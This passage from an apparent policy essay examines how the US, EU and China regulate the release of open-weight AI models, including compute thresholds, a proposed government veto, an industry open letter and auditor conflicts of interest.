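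By then Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent auditors to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release the models her plan covers, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had also discussed letting the government block unsafe models. Either plan could give outsiders more power to block a release than the FRONTIER Act would.

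### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Another bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would have the government promote American open models. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 and went to the full committee, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). It too will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

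The bill would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to using American open models. The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries", including their censorship, their safeguards against misuse, and whether they could help someone make weapons. It would then publish a comparison with American models.

*GT Voice*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious reason to defend Chinese models, but its complaint is partly fair. A model that helps someone design a weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer is in Beijing or San Francisco. The Commerce Department would also be promoting one group of products while judging their competitors. There is still reason to look harder at models made under a rival state's control, since that state might have influenced their training.

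### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives free and open-source general-purpose models a limited exemption. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still meet the Act's requirements on copyright and training data.

An open-source model that poses "systemic risk" loses this exemption. The law presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. A model below that threshold still needs an open licence to be exempt. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses, so Kimi K3's special terms for large hosts would probably disqualify it.

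Inkling shows how differently two governments can draw the line. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per token for each parameter in use:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

This rough estimate, which leaves out later training, puts Inkling slightly above the European threshold. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about nine times the estimate for Inkling.

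European developers don't need permission to publish a model with systemic risk. They must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, so officials may hear about it before release. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and can fine it for refusing. But a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

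### China's call for shared rules

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants model developers and open-source communities to write rules together. Developers would explain a model's risks and prohibited uses, and tell people what security responsibilities they take on by downloading it.

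This gives communities a clearer role than either American bill does. But the proposed rules mostly cover what people do with a model after its release, and TC260's framework is guidance rather than law. Communities around single models rarely last long enough to write rules, so hosting platforms, or organisations that make several models, would probably have to write them.

The Chinese state can also shape open-weight models without deciding whether developers may release them. Companies need its approval to offer chatbots to the public, which gives them a reason to build in political refusals like DeepSeek-R1's.

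### Should a government be able to refuse?

The best argument for giving governments a veto is that they can stop any developer in their territory, including the least cautious, and not just those that volunteer for tests. They can also act on behalf of people who have never heard of a model. A schoolteacher who can't join OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can still vote against a government that does nothing about forged messages.

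The strongest objection is that a national veto doesn't apply to foreign developers. If the US government blocked an American model and a Chinese company published an equally capable one a month later, Americans could download the Chinese one. The American company would have lost its lead, and the veto would have protected people for only a month. That month could matter if defenders used it to repair their systems, but it probably wouldn't help someone whom a stranger wanted to impersonate. Cantwell's plan to agree on common safety standards with allies would help only if the countries with the best developers took part.

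Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, raised a different objection when he told a conference that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. This is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker argument against giving an agency the power to refuse a release and letting it update the tests.

A government could also abuse a veto. If Beijing had held a veto over every version of DeepSeek-R1, it would surely have blocked Perplexity's uncensored one. Any government with a veto should be able to use it only for a short list of dangers set out in law, and should have to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

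### The letter of July 2026

Many companies want governments to stay out of release decisions. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft's copy lists more than 200 signatories, mostly companies and investors, with a few non-profits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also think openness improves safety, because more people can find and fix a model's faults. They ask politicians to fund computing power for researchers and avoid "premature restrictions".

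The signatories admit that developers lose control of released weights, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for most products, since a company can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can withdraw open weights once a model has caused harm. A better standard would also count evidence from pre-release tests, which the signatories say they support.

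Anthropic isn't on the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews of all models, which would be hard to reconcile with the letter. He has also suggested that Chinese developers broke American rules. But a company's absence doesn't prove that it opposes open weights, because Thinking Machines isn't on the list either.

### Who gains from each position?

Open weights give Nvidia, AMD and Intel more potential customers for their chips, so these chipmakers depend less on a few large laboratories. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting models they didn't pay to train. Start-ups that build on open models can spend less on AI.

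The signatories also defend distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Some open-weight developers use it, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines also sells the hosted fine-tuning that it recommends as a stage before release.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its business. Mandatory reviews would also be harder for a small open-weight developer to afford. But Amodei's proposal would apply to Anthropic too. A company's business doesn't reliably predict its position, since OpenAI and Google also earn most of their AI income from closed models, yet they signed the letter.

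Countries that can't train advanced models have an especially strong reason to want open weights. In June 2026 the US government suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Tech Brew reported. A foreign hospital that relies on a closed American model could lose it overnight, but it could keep using a model it had downloaded. A badly tested open model could also help someone attack these countries' hospitals, and they have no say in whether a company in California or Beijing publishes it.

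The American government's interests can overlap with those of its largest companies. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board after Jensen Huang resigned, and Huang returned 11 days later. This is a reason to want the rationale for Trump's exemption of open weights in writing, though it doesn't show that he made the exemption to help Nvidia.

### What an interest does and doesn't show

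Huang profits when more people run open-weight models, but that doesn't make him wrong to say they improve security. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate a real attack. Amodei may likewise be right that some open models are dangerous, even though he sells closed ones.

A stake in the outcome matters much more when people have to take someone's word that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and its developer would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. The developer's assurance raises the chance that the model is safe only to about 54% (95 ÷ 175). Suppose an independent tester would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. The tester's assurance raises the chance to about 82% (90 ÷ 110), although the tester is more likely than the developer to reject a safe model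 by mistake.

A developer's own interest in the decision matters less if it publishes evidence that other people can check. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to repeat Thinking Machines' fine-tuning tests, at least in outline. Before release, everyone else has to rely on the developer or on the testers it gives access to.

People's interests also help to explain what they leave out. The signatories of the July letter discuss attackers and defenders in detail but never mention fake nude images or forged messages. Few of them would lose much from either. They may have chosen to concentrate on cybersecurity, but a politician who heard only from them could easily overlook the people shown in fake nude images.

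Testers also have interests that could affect their findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. A developer couldn't make payment for its yearly audits depend on the result. But it would still choose its auditor, and an auditor who expected to be replaced after a critical report would have a reason to write a more favourable one. The government could instead collect the fees and assign auditors at random from an approved list.
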